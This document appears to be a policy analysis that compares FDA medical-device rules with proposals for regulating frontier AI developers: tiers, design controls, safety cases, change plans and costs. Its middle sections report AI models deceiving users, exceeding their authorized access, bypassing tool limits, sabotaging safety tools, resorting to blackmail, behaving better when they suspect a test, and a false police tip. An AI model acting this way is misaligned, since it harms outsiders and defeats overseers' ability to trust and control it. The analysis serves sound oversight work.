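Birch earns $60 million. It trained its model with only 5 × 10^24 operations but lets it compute for a long time before answering. Programmers buy access to the model, which is nearly as capable as the best in the world and very good at finding software flaws.

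Cedar earns $300 million from an old, weak model, while investors fund its research at $3 billion a year. Cedar has also trained a much stronger model, using 8 × 10^26 operations. This model is the most capable of the three, but Cedar has never released it. Its staff use it to help design the next one.

| Measure | Highest risk | Middle | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Cedar | Alder | Birch |
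| Revenue | Alder | Cedar | Birch |
| Benchmarks, all models | Cedar | Birch | Alder |
| Benchmarks, released models only | Birch | Alder | Cedar |
| Hazard levels | Birch or Cedar | Birch or Cedar | Alder |
| Setting of use | Alder | Birch | Cedar |

Each company comes first on at least one measure and last on another. The hazard ranking depends on whether officials worry more about Birch's customers attacking computer systems or about Cedar losing control of its model.

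California's law would exempt Cedar from the duty that fits it best. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that training a large enough model makes a company a frontier developer, so Cedar would qualify even though it has released nothing since. But only large developers must send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to GovBuddy's *SB 53*, and Cedar's revenue is too low for it to count as one. The EU's AI Act might still apply to Cedar, since Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models a company never releases publicly.

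A regulator could set thresholds on several measures, examine any company that crossed at least one, and assign its tier based on the examination. Computing power and research spending would be most useful for finding Cedar, whose best model outsiders can't test. Capability tests would be most useful for finding Birch, because anyone can buy access to its model. Combining the measures would also bring in Alder, whose model probably doesn't need the strictest review. Brundage and colleagues suggest that technically knowledgeable regulators could quickly grant exemptions in such cases.

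### If every new model started in the top tier

Novel devices start in Class III by default. Applying that rule to AI would require defining a "new" model. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that developers often make models by modifying or combining existing ones, and that it would make little sense to treat every small change as a new model.

If a regulator adopted the substantial equivalence test for AI, an update could keep its predecessor's tier as long as it had the same uses and did not raise different safety questions. A new generation would usually fail, because developers build it to do things the last one couldn't. A model that could work unsupervised for much longer, for example, would raise new questions about control. Nearly every generation from a leading developer would therefore start in the top tier. That would suit people who want every frontier model fully reviewed before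 release, but it would do little to distinguish between those models.

The rule would also apply to new systems that are harmless. Congress took 21 years to create the De Novo route for low-risk devices stuck in Class III, and an AI scheme would need a similar route from the start. The law gives FDA 120 days for a De Novo decision. If an AI developer finished a new generation every four months, a review of that length would end about when the next generation was ready.

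A narrower rule could treat a model as new only if it was better at something dangerous, such as cyberattacks, than any model the regulator had already examined. Alder's model could then go straight to a lower tier. But a familiar capability can still be dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry about a future in which models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons. The regulator would need evidence that a capability did little harm, not just that it had existed for a while, before moving it to a lower tier.

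The rules for minor updates would need to guard against predicate creep. If each update to Birch's model were 5% better at finding software flaws than the one before, each might look equivalent to its predecessor, but after 15 updates the model would be about twice as good as the one that had the full review. The regulator could instead compare every update with the last fully reviewed model. If the limit were a 20% improvement, the fourth update would need a new review.

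If all frontier developers had to follow the same development rules, as Class II and Class III device makers do, putting a model in the wrong tier could lead to too much or too little testing but would not change those rules. The only decision needed to apply the rules to a company would be whether it was above or below the line. That is easier than ranking Alder, Birch and Cedar, though a line based on revenue or training compute alone would still leave out Birch.

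## Which design-control practices carry over to AI models?

Design controls for medical devices rely on engineers deciding what a product should do and then building each part to do it. Developers of frontier models instead set up a training process, in which software adjusts billions of numbers until the model's answers score well, and then test the model to find out what it can do. Rules about how a company makes decisions still work under these conditions, but rules that depend on knowing how the product works inside mostly do not.

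### Practices that need little change

A device company writes acceptance criteria into its designs before it tests them. An AI developer can do the same. For example, it can set a limit on how often a model may deceive its users before testing the model, and hold back any model that exceeds the limit. Setting the criteria first matters because a team that already has test results and a launch date can usually find a reason to accept the results.

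In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds. The company had described the model as state-of-the-art in software engineering, cybersecurity and science, so it had a lot to gain from selling it. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorized scope and whether it reported the actions it had taken.

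The Astra decision is good evidence that a release criterion can stop a valuable product. It is weaker evidence about criteria set in advance, because the news reports do not establish whether OpenAI wrote down its criterion before testing. Comparing a model with its predecessor also shares a weakness with 510(k) clearance, since both models could be unsafe. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. OpenAI could partly meet that objection by showing its criteria to an outside body before each round of tests.

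Independent review of any product depends on expertise and access. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model did during a task, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some relevant transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. These contained a fourth incident, from January, so preparing for an outside review had exposed a gap in the company's own. Anthropic gave METR wide access for an initial eight weeks and allowed employees to share confidential information with it. FDA no longer explicitly requires an independent design reviewer, so an AI certificate that required one would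 be stricter than the current device rule.

Change control carries over as a procedure, though it may require more retesting. A developer can document, test and approve a new filter or tool permission much as it would any other software change. The effects of changing the model itself are harder to contain. The pump company could skip its trial with nurses after editing the monitoring software because the screens were a separate component, but a trained model isn't divided up that way. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which a model trained on coding tasks began hiding its intentions and sabotaging safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to. A developer that changes how it trains a model to code therefore can't assume that its earlier tests for honesty still apply.

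Design planning needs little adaptation. Design transfer may be easier for AI models than for devices, because a developer can copy a model's weights exactly without relying on factory staff to read a drawing correctly. The developer still has to confirm that the public service has the same filters and tools as the version its staff tested.

Corrective action belongs to the wider quality system. A manufacturer contains a fault, finds and fixes its cause, and checks whether the same fault exists elsewhere. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a classifier, a program that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million for Claude to examine more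 closely, and Claude found the same four incidents and no others as severe. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, after an unreleased model reached outside systems. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also began rewriting its safety rules. A certificate could add deadlines for such work and an outside check that the fixes held.

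### Requirements and tests

If a pump company requires the motor to stop before an extra 0.5 mL has flowed, an engineer can build a part that stops it. An AI developer that requires its model to be honest has no such part to build, so it trains the model with examples and rewards and finds out afterwards how well that worked. A useful requirement for a model would therefore describe behavior that testers can measure and set a maximum failure rate. For example, it might say that when an agent could not finish a task, it must admit this at least 999 times out of 1,000.

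Developers also can't list every hazard before training, because models acquire abilities that nobody planned. A device company settles its design inputs early and revises them if necessary, but an AI developer would need a second round of requirements once it knew what the model could do, and probably another whenever it gave the model a new tool.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) notes that it may define catastrophic risk differently from the company's older Preparedness Framework. The newer document, published in May, explains how OpenAI's practices meet new laws in California and the EU, while the older one sets out the company's own approach to severe risks. There are good reasons for the definitions to differ, but under design controls OpenAI would also need a procedure for resolving any conflict between them.

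Verification has to become statistical because a model may act differently each time it attempts the same task, whereas an engineer who tests a pump's cutoff twice should get nearly the same result. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. Someone who checked only one run at random would have had a 79% chance of seeing no unsanctioned actions.

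Rarer faults take many more runs to find. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 100, there is a 65% chance that 43 runs will show no failures. As a rule of thumb, if testers see no failures in *n* independent runs, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that a model fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, they would need about 30,000 runs without a failure. Even then, a service that handled ten million tasks a day could fail up to 1,000 times a day.

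This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which may be false if it recognizes the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases where a model identified the test it was taking and obtained the answers. According to the brokerage Upstox, Anthropic also found that the same model generally complied more with safety expectations when it suspected a test, though the company called the effect moderate. Anthropic did not think this was hiding important problems, because it had improved its tests and had evidence from pilot use and from tools for studying the model's internal workings.

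FDA requires device makers to test the finished product instead of a prototype. Doing the same for an AI model is not enough, because the model can behave differently in use than it did in testing. Developers can make tests more like real work, but they also need to keep checking the model after release.

### From design file to safety case

A design history file shows that a company did the required work. For a pump, the file is also strong evidence that the design is safe, because it includes a test for each known hazard. An AI model's file could contain thousands of test results without showing that they covered the right behavior. The developer would also need to provide a safety case, a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

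*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) came close to this for the company's models of summer 2025. It argued that the risk of those models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published an internal review and an independent review by METR alongside the report. The argument excluded threats in which people's harmful intentions play a central role (Anthropic, 2025). A certificate would need a separate argument about those threats, such as people seeking help to make a biological weapon.

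Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) is a similar document for Claude Mythos Preview, dated April 7, 2026. Three days later, Anthropic corrected it to make clear that testers had attacked one key component of the company's monitoring system, not the whole system. The document's dated list of changes is good change control. The correction also shows why reviewers need to see the details, since a weakness in an untested component could undermine the argument. Anthropic withheld some passages from the public but let technical employees read them. It also planned to show them to some outside reviewers and ask whether the redactions were appropriate.

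### Tracing causes and validating every use

The pump's matrix linked a delay setting to the 0.5 mL limit, but a trained model has no setting that keeps it within its authorized access. That behavior depends on a huge number of values that training adjusted together, many of which also affect other behavior. IEC 62304, the software standard, requires a detailed design for each unit of its riskiest class of software, and nobody could write one for a frontier model's internals.

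Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behavior, but the explanation may lie in its training data. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company investigated why Claude had resorted to blackmail. Anthropic believes the original source was internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and says newer models no longer behave this way. This explanation may help the company train better models. But Anthropic reached it only after seeing the behavior, and a judgment about a vast amount of text is much less precise than finding a worn clamp in a pump.

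Developers can work around part of this problem by putting safeguards outside the model. A program that blocks certain actions has a written design, so engineers can trace it to a requirement and test it separately. But it can only block actions it recognizes as forbidden, so it may miss a persuasive lie that looks like any other text.

Validation is hard to carry over to a general-purpose model because the model has no fixed intended use. A company that sells an agent for booking hospital appointments could recruit typical schedulers and watch them use it, much as the pump company did with nurses. The developer of the underlying model can only test a sample of the ways customers might use it. A certificate could require a broad sample and a procedure for adding to it, but a good result would not validate the model for uses outside the sample.

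### One traceability row for an AI agent

The row below uses invented figures for a hypothetical agent that browses the web and fills in forms for its users. It follows the same chain as the pump's matrix but adds a final monitoring step, because tests before release can't establish how the agent will behave.

| Link | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The agent acts outside its authorized access |
| Requirement | It acts on outside systems only as the task's written scope allows; if it cannot finish within that scope, it stops and reports |
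| Design features | Training to stop and ask; a separate control that compares each action with the scope and blocks anything else |
| Verification | No action outside the scope in 30,000 tasks on imitation websites, none of which the agent can finish as instructed; separate attempts to defeat the control |
| Validation | Typical users give the agent their own loosely worded tasks in a closed copy of the web, then judge whether they would have approved each action |
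| Residual risk | Rare attempts that the control also misses; harmful actions within a badly written scope |
| Monitoring in use | Software checks each log within 24 hours; staff notify any affected organization within 72 hours after that and add the case to the tests |

Engineers could trace the separate control to its requirement as they would any part of the pump, but they could link the training to that requirement only through test results.

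### How the row would have fared in practice

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes several failures of this kind. Claude ran commands on other organizations' servers, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed limits on its web-fetching tool. US government agencies ran some of the sites. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal and the behavior significantly less severe than the incidents it reported in July and September.

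In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18 it sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam.

A clearer requirement might have prevented some of these failures. Park's *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, relays Anthropic's view that specifying each evaluation's targets, permitted actions and network boundaries could have helped. A rule against submitting real forms would have been an obvious precaution for the Philadelphia task. But users give agents ambiguous tasks every day, as Anthropic also noted, so a developer can't rely on clearly scoped tasks.

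The separate control looks like the most useful link. It could have blocked the police form however the model had interpreted its task. It might have missed the restricted data if the scope had only listed permitted sites, because an agent may be allowed to visit a site but not to read everything on it. The limits on the fetching tool were already a kind of control, and several models got around them, so the row includes separate attempts to defeat the control.

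Anthropic has since built new tooling that it says blocked every case in the report (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). That is a sensible minimum for a corrective action, but the company already knew about those cases. Blocking cases that an independent tester devised would be stronger evidence.

The row's verification test might also have exposed the problem, because it gives the agent tasks that it can't finish as instructed. Most of the cases were what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. However, it is easier to think of such a test after reading the report. It is also unclear how many runs the test would have needed, since Rijo points out that Anthropic did not give the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred.

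Many of the failures happened during testing. Evaluators had used the live internet, as was common among AI companies, because it is hard to imitate realistically. A closed copy of the web would have protected outsiders, but a model might more easily recognize it as a test. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works.

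Monitoring found the failures, but slowly. A review of transcripts that began in July found most of them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the Philadelphia police on October 7, 81 days after the tip. Under the hypothetical deadlines in the table row, the police would have heard by July 22 if the software had recognized the problem.

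The more serious incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July and September had a simpler immediate cause. An outside partner misconfigured the tests it had built, so Claude had access to the open internet when it was supposed to be in a closed simulation. A device maker would treat this as a supplier's error that its own checks had missed. Checking that a test network is closed requires no understanding of the model. But Anthropic also found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet, and was willing to take harmful actions to complete its task. A closed network would have prevented the harm, but the model would still have had both tendencies.

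### Changes agreed in advance

FDA has already adapted change control to medical software that its makers keep retraining. A device maker normally needs a new authorization for each significant change, which works poorly for such software. FDA therefore lets companies submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains that a company can then make the preapproved changes without applying separately for each one. Ropes & Gray (2024), another law firm, notes that such plans may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve over time.

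FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. Companies can submit plans with a 510(k), a De Novo request or a PMA application. Baumhardt (2025) writes in *Small Change* that FDA broadened the draft guidance from machine learning to AI-enabled device software in general but changed little else.

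Suppose a company sells software that looks for collapsed lungs in X-rays, and wants to retrain it every year on images from more hospitals. Its plan could specify the kind of new images, a fixed set of test cases, the minimum accuracy for each brand of X-ray machine, and what the company will do if a new version falls short. If the version passes, the company can release it without asking FDA again. To make the software look for tumors as well, the company will need a new submission because that changes the intended use. The August 2025 guidance also covers when a modification still requires a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

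With a plan, then, FDA approves a method and a set of limits once instead of reviewing each version. This works if the company can predict what a change will do and choose a test that would reveal a problem. Some changes to an AI agent would fit such a plan much better than others:

| Change | Could a plan cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Block more kinds of action | Yes | Engineers can test the control separately |
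| Retrain the agent to stop when it can't finish | Probably | The aim is narrow, but the company would have to repeat all its safety tests in case other behavior changed |
| Let the agent send email | Only if the first review covered email | A new tool brings new hazards |
| Let it work alone for a week instead of an hour | Probably not | Small errors can build up, and a person may notice them too late |
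| Replace the model with a new generation | No | The company can't describe its abilities or their impact before training it |

A plan for the retraining in the second row should compare each version with the last one that had a full review, to avoid predicate creep, the buildup of small changes across successive comparisons.

FDA's plans cover specific changes to a device it has already reviewed. A regulator could try to cover new generations of AI models with a similar plan, which would let a developer release any future model that stayed below preset levels of dangerous capability and passed fixed safety tests. But this plan would cover models that nobody had made yet, and the tests might miss an ability that no one had thought of.

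Smaller releases can also decline on safety tests. If OpenAI had been working under a plan that ruled out any such decline, it would have had to correct GPT-6.1 Astra or apply for a new review before releasing it.

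## What the device rules cost, and who paid

Even the practices that carry over easily to AI would cost developers money. For medical devices, the available estimates suggest that design controls cost a company far less than getting a high-risk product through premarket review. Companies also pay extra when two regulators require nearly the same thing in different forms. Small companies have often paid the most relative to their size, so rules that are cheap for an industry as a whole can still be expensive for some companies in it.

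### Design controls

In 1996, FDA estimated that its new quality rule would cost the US industry $81.9 million a year, including $57.5 million for design controls. Consumer prices have slightly more than doubled since then, so these amounts are roughly $170 million and $120 million in today's dollars. The estimates include only the cost of work that companies weren't already doing.

Most of the money for design controls would go on testing. Verification, in which FDA included validation, accounted for $45.6 million, compared with $6.2 million for design reviews, $4 million for handling changes and $1.2 million for planning. GAO's *Medical Devices Current Good Manufacturing Practice Final Rule and Quality System Regulation* (1996), a review by Congress's auditors, gives about 2.1 million hours a year for paperwork under the whole rule. That is an average of about 290 hours for each of 7,237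 sites, or seven weeks of one person's work.

The cost per site did not rise steadily with size:

| Employees at the site | Average yearly cost for a manufacturer that designs its own devices | Cost as a share of sales, all types of site |
|---|---|---|
| 1–19 | $11,085 | 1.36% |
| 20–99 | $25,800 | 0.35% |
| 100–249 | $22,748 | 0.09% |
| 250 or more | $12,258 | 0.01% |

The largest sites would pay less than medium-sized ones because they already met more of the new requirements. Sites with fewer than 20 employees would pay 43% of the industry's total cost, and those with 250 or more would pay 4%. FDA expected that small companies with specialized products might be able to pass the cost on to customers. A small company that competed with large ones on price alone would have to accept lower profits.

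FDA concluded that the rule would significantly affect many small businesses. To help them, it left component suppliers out of the rule and prepared guidance with sample procedures that companies could adapt. It also let companies use their own staff, including non-engineers, as independent design reviewers. But FDA did not exempt small makers of Class II and Class III devices, because a failure of those devices could harm the public. State AI laws, by contrast, exempt smaller developers from some duties.

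### The benefits FDA expected

FDA predicted that the rule would prevent 36 to 44 deaths and 484 to 677 serious injuries a year. FDA started with reports of deaths in 1991 and estimated that failures of Class II and Class III devices had contributed to 164 of them. It estimated from recall records that 30% of such failures came from the design, which gives 49 deaths. Eastern Research Group, FDA's contractor, asked a panel of engineers and regulatory specialists to examine 100 randomly chosen design-related recalls. Their judgments implied that design controls would have prevented about 73% of the recalls, and 73% of 49 deaths is 36. The higher figures came from an adjustment for unreported deaths and from a second way of counting.

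At $5 million per life, the prevented deaths would be worth $180 million to $220 million a year. FDA also expected 67 fewer recalls a year, which would save companies about $29 million. On these figures, the rule would pay for itself if it prevented 11 deaths a year. At $1.6 million per life, the lowest estimate FDA cited, preventing 36 deaths would be worth about $58 million, and the rule would barely break even with the recall savings included. FDA did not put a dollar value on preventing injuries, which would add to the benefits.

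The 73% figure is probably the weakest part of the calculation, because the panel was judging recalls that had already happened, and a fault is easier to spot afterwards than during development. FDA also assumed that faults that led to deaths were as preventable as those that led to recalls. The whole calculation was a forecast, so it explains why FDA thought design controls were worth the money but is not evidence that they worked.

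Many companies thought FDA's cost estimate was too low. The Health Industry Manufacturers Association, a trade group, complained about the figures for training, maintenance and documentation, and the contractor agreed that it had not fully counted initial training and added the missing costs. FDA thought the final estimate was probably too high, because many exporters had adopted a similar international standard since the contractor assessed the industry in 1993. Even if companies had passed on the whole cost to customers, device prices would have risen by only about 0.13% on average. If they had passed on none of it, their profits would have fallen by about 1.9% on average, and by 4.3% in dental equipment.

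### Premarket review

The best-known figures for premarket review come from a survey of 204 companies. Makower, Meer and Denend (2010), in *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation*, found that bringing a 510(k) device from concept to clearance cost an average of $31 million, including $24 million on FDA-dependent or FDA-related stages. For a PMA device, the total was $94 million, including $75 million on those stages. In today's dollars, spending on those stages would be roughly $37 million for a 510(k) device and $115 million for a PMA device.

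The survey calculated the $24 million by multiplying the months a company spent on each stage, including clinical trials, by its average monthly spending. Companies spent about $520,000 a month while they sought 510(k) clearance, which took an average of 10 months from the first filing, for a total of around $5 million. Most of the $24 million must therefore have been spent on other stages. A careful company would have run some of the trials even if FDA had not required them.

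The companies were not typical either. Most were small, early-stage businesses with a single family of products, and half had 33 employees or fewer. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association, the National Venture Capital Association and several state industry groups supported the survey, and the two national associations sent it to their members. Makower and his coauthors acknowledged that companies with complaints might have been more likely to respond. They also thought most participants were working on innovative devices that needed clinical data, not simple extensions of existing products. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers checked their calculations but not their method.

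Jeffrey Shuren, who ran FDA's device center, strongly disputed the findings. In MedCity News' *Stanford report on medical device regulatory costs ‘highly flawed’*, he objected that only about 20% of eligible companies had taken part, which would overrepresent unhappy ones. He also thought it unfair to count costs from a company's first conversation with FDA, since the agency talks to companies while they are still developing a product. Makower replied that the real problem was how hard it had become to get FDA's permission for clinical trials.

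House Democrats then asked the editors of three leading medical journals to review the survey. MedCity News reported that all three had concerns about conflicts of interest and concluded that the survey was not fit for a peer-reviewed journal. One of them, Gregory Curfman of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, wrote that "it is not really a study at all". The reviewers also complained that some respondents had never taken a product through FDA review, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's record of a July 2011 hearing, *Regulatory Reform Series, Part 5--FDA Medical Device Regulation* (2012).

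The survey is still reasonable evidence that a novel device can cost tens of millions of dollars before its first sale, but poor evidence of how much of that cost FDA causes or of what an ordinary 510(k) device costs.

Companies in the survey also reported that their devices reached American patients an average of two years later than patients elsewhere. Some of that time went into gathering better evidence. Curfman told the hearing that a company could sell a high-risk device in Europe without first showing that it improved patients' health.

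FDA's own fees are small by comparison. FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* lists the rates for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026:

| Fee | Standard | Small business |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | $28,653 | $7,163 |
| De Novo request | $191,020 | $47,755 |
| PMA | $636,732 | $159,183 |
| Annual registration of a site | $13,785 | Same, unless FDA grants a hardship waiver |

PMA and De Novo application fees rose 10% from FY 2026 to FY 2027, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. Even so, the standard PMA fee is less than 1% of the $75 million in the survey. Small businesses pay a quarter of the standard application fees, but this discount does little to reduce the larger costs of testing and waiting.

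### The cost of going first

*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2016), by Ariel Dora Stern of Harvard Business School, found that the first company to enter a new category of high-risk device spent 34% (7.2 months) longer in the approval process than companies that followed. These figures imply that a follower waited about 21 months and a pioneer about 28. According to an earlier abstract of the paper, the data covered approvals from 1977 to 2007 and compared each pioneer with the first company to follow it. Earlier studies of drugs had instead found an advantage for companies that moved early.

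Stern estimated that a delay of this length adds more than 7% to the cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. Fierce Biotech's *Study* puts this at $6.7 million, on top of an average cost of $94 million. Makower's survey has the same average, so the dollar figure may share the survey's weaknesses. The 34% figure is much more reliable because it comes from approval records.

Small companies seem to have responded by letting others enter new markets first. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that financially constrained companies were 25% to 52% less common among pioneers than among followers. This fits the idea that they could not afford the wait, though they may also have had other reasons to avoid new markets. Lighter review may help small companies, since Rogers links deregulation to faster innovation and more opportunity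 for them.

Stern also found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was. The Smith School article attributes the delays to regulatory uncertainty. This is encouraging for AI, because a regulator can reduce that uncertainty by publishing its criteria before the first developer applies. Without clear criteria, the leading AI developers could face the delay that pioneers face with each new generation of models.

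### Two sets of similar rules

Before February 2026, a company that sold devices in the United States and abroad often had to follow both FDA's quality regulation and ISO 13485. The two required much the same work, but the company had to prepare for separate inspections, train its staff on both, and keep some records only because FDA's regulation required them. FDA's 2024 economic analysis, *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments*, estimated that switching to ISO 13485 would save companies a net $532 million a year.

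The estimated net saving depends almost entirely on how much compliance effort a company following both sets of rules would save. FDA's experts thought it would save between 5% and 25%, and the analysis used 10%. At 5%, the net saving would be $262 million, and at 25%, $1.34 billion. FDA did not try to compare the old and new rules provision by provision because it considered that impossible.

About 93% of the savings came from design controls. If $539 million is 10% of the cost of design-control labor, that labor costs about $5.4 billion a year, nearly 100 times the 1996 estimate. Much of the gap arises because the 1996 figure covered only added work, while the 2024 analysis counted all of it, at higher wages and at nearly three times as many sites. But the 2024 analysis also counted design-control savings for companies that only sterilize or repackage devices, although FDA had found in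 1996 that design controls would not affect them. The $532 million is therefore probably too high, even if the 10% is right.

The savings were also uneven. About 75% would go to foreign sites. FDA assumed that US sites with fewer than 10 employees did not sell abroad and so had never followed ISO 13485. These 5,352 sites would gain nothing from the change and each pay about $1,268 a year, mostly to rewrite documents and train someone in the new standard. All other sites would save about $27,000 a year on average. FDA could have spared the smallest companies by letting them keep the old rule, but it decided that two systems would cause confusion and defeat the purpose of a single standard.

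Frontier AI developers face separate rules in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union, and may soon face a federal law. They could save money if regulators accepted the same safety framework, test records and, where required, audit, much as FDA accepts some international audits of device makers. The largest developers would gain the most because they are the ones that fall under every law. A small developer that had dealt with only one state might have to pay to switch.

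The device savings are only a loose guide, however, because FDA was replacing one rule with a similar one, while the state AI laws differ more in substance. Of the three states, only Illinois will require an annual audit, so lawmakers who wanted a single rule would have to decide whether to require one of every large developer. A single rule that included this requirement could cost some developers more than the separate laws would.

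Europe's Medical Device Regulation imposed new requirements before there were enough certifiers to check them. From May 2021, manufacturers had to get new certificates even for devices they had sold for years, and many had to pay for more clinical evidence. By October 2022, they had submitted 8,120 applications to Europe's private certifiers, which had issued only 1,990 certificates, according to the European Commission. Lawmakers responded in 2023 by extending the deadlines to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk. In December 2025, the Commission proposed simpler rules that would also end the five-year limit on certificates. Frontier AI has few qualified auditors, so an early deadline for certificates could cause a similar backlog.

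### What similar costs would mean for AI developers

If getting one model approved cost an AI developer $75 million, the survey's figure for a PMA device, that would equal 15% of a year's revenue for a company at the state laws' $500 million threshold. For a company at the threshold Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, $1 billion a year in AI research and development spending, it would equal 7.5% of that spending.

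Other device costs are much lower. Based on the hours in FDA's 2024 analysis, a site with at least 250 employees spends about 8,300 hours a year on design controls, which is the work of about four full-time employees and costs just under $1 million. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a deep audit of an AI company might cost several million dollars a year. The table compares these amounts with the revenue of the company at the threshold and of the invented developers Alder, Birch and Cedar, assuming the audit costs $5 million.

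| Developer | Yearly revenue | Design-control labor, $1 million | Deep audit, $5 million | Product approval, $75 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $40 billion | Less than 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Company at the threshold | $500 million | 0.2% | 1% | 15% |
| Cedar | $300 million | 0.3% | 1.7% | 25% |
| Birch | $60 million | 1.7% | 8.3% | 125% |

All of these costs would be negligible for Alder. Birch could probably afford design controls, but getting a single model approved would cost more than Birch earns in a year. Cedar has little revenue, but its investors give it $3 billion a year for research, and $75 million is 2.5% of that. Revenue is therefore a bad guide to what a well-funded start-up can afford.

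The 15% is an illustration, and it could be far too high. Much of the $75 million paid for clinical trials, which an AI model would not need, and for running a company while it waited for approval. The PMA devices in the survey took an average of 54 months from first contact with FDA to approval. Spread over that time, $75 million is about $17 million a year, or 3.3% of the threshold company's revenue. The design-control figure is also inexact, because testing a frontier model takes computing power and specialists that a device maker doesn't need.

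The burden could also be higher than 15%. A device maker may sell an approved product for years, but an AI developer that released three new models a year would need three approvals, costing $225 million. Delay could matter even more. If a new model would bring in an extra $10 million a month, the pioneers' extra delay of 7.2 months would cost its developer $72 million in sales, almost as much as the approval itself. By then a competitor might have released a better model.

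## Are devices in stricter tiers recalled less often?

Manufacturers have recalled devices with premarket approval more often than devices with 510(k) clearance, even though approval costs a company far more. By the end of 2019, they had recalled about 27% of the devices that FDA approved between 2008 and 2017, and about 11% of those it cleared in the same years. Other researchers have reported the opposite, mainly because they counted differently. Neither result shows whether premarket approval makes devices safer, because FDA reserves it for devices that are riskier to begin with.

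### Shares and rates

In *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process*, Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011) examined the 113 recalls from 2005 through 2009 that FDA thought could involve serious health problems or death. Of the recalled devices, 80 (71%) had 510(k) clearance, 21 (19%) had premarket approval, and 8 (7%) had been exempt from review. They concluded that the review process needed reform. Healio (2024) reports almost the same 510(k) share for heart devices, at 71.3% of those with a Class I recall between 2013 and 2022.

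These percentages are shares of all recalls, and they depend on how many devices of each kind are on the market. FDA clears about 90 devices for each one it approves. Cleared devices would therefore account for most recalls even if each were fairly safe.

Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, calculated recall rates instead. They checked which of all the devices FDA cleared or approved over ten years had been recalled by the end of 2019.

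| | Cleared through 510(k) | Approved through PMA |
|---|---|---|
| Devices, 2008–2017 | 28,246 | 310 |
| Had any recall | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| Had a Class I recall | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |
| Estimated chance of any recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |
| Estimated chance of a Class I recall within nine years | 0.9% | 5.8% |

Cleared devices made up 93% of the devices with a Class I recall but 99% of all the devices, so they were underrepresented among the recalls. Their share of recalls alone would suggest the opposite. The same pattern probably holds for the 2011 figures. If approved devices were anywhere near as rare then, their 19% share of the most serious recalls was many times their share of the market.

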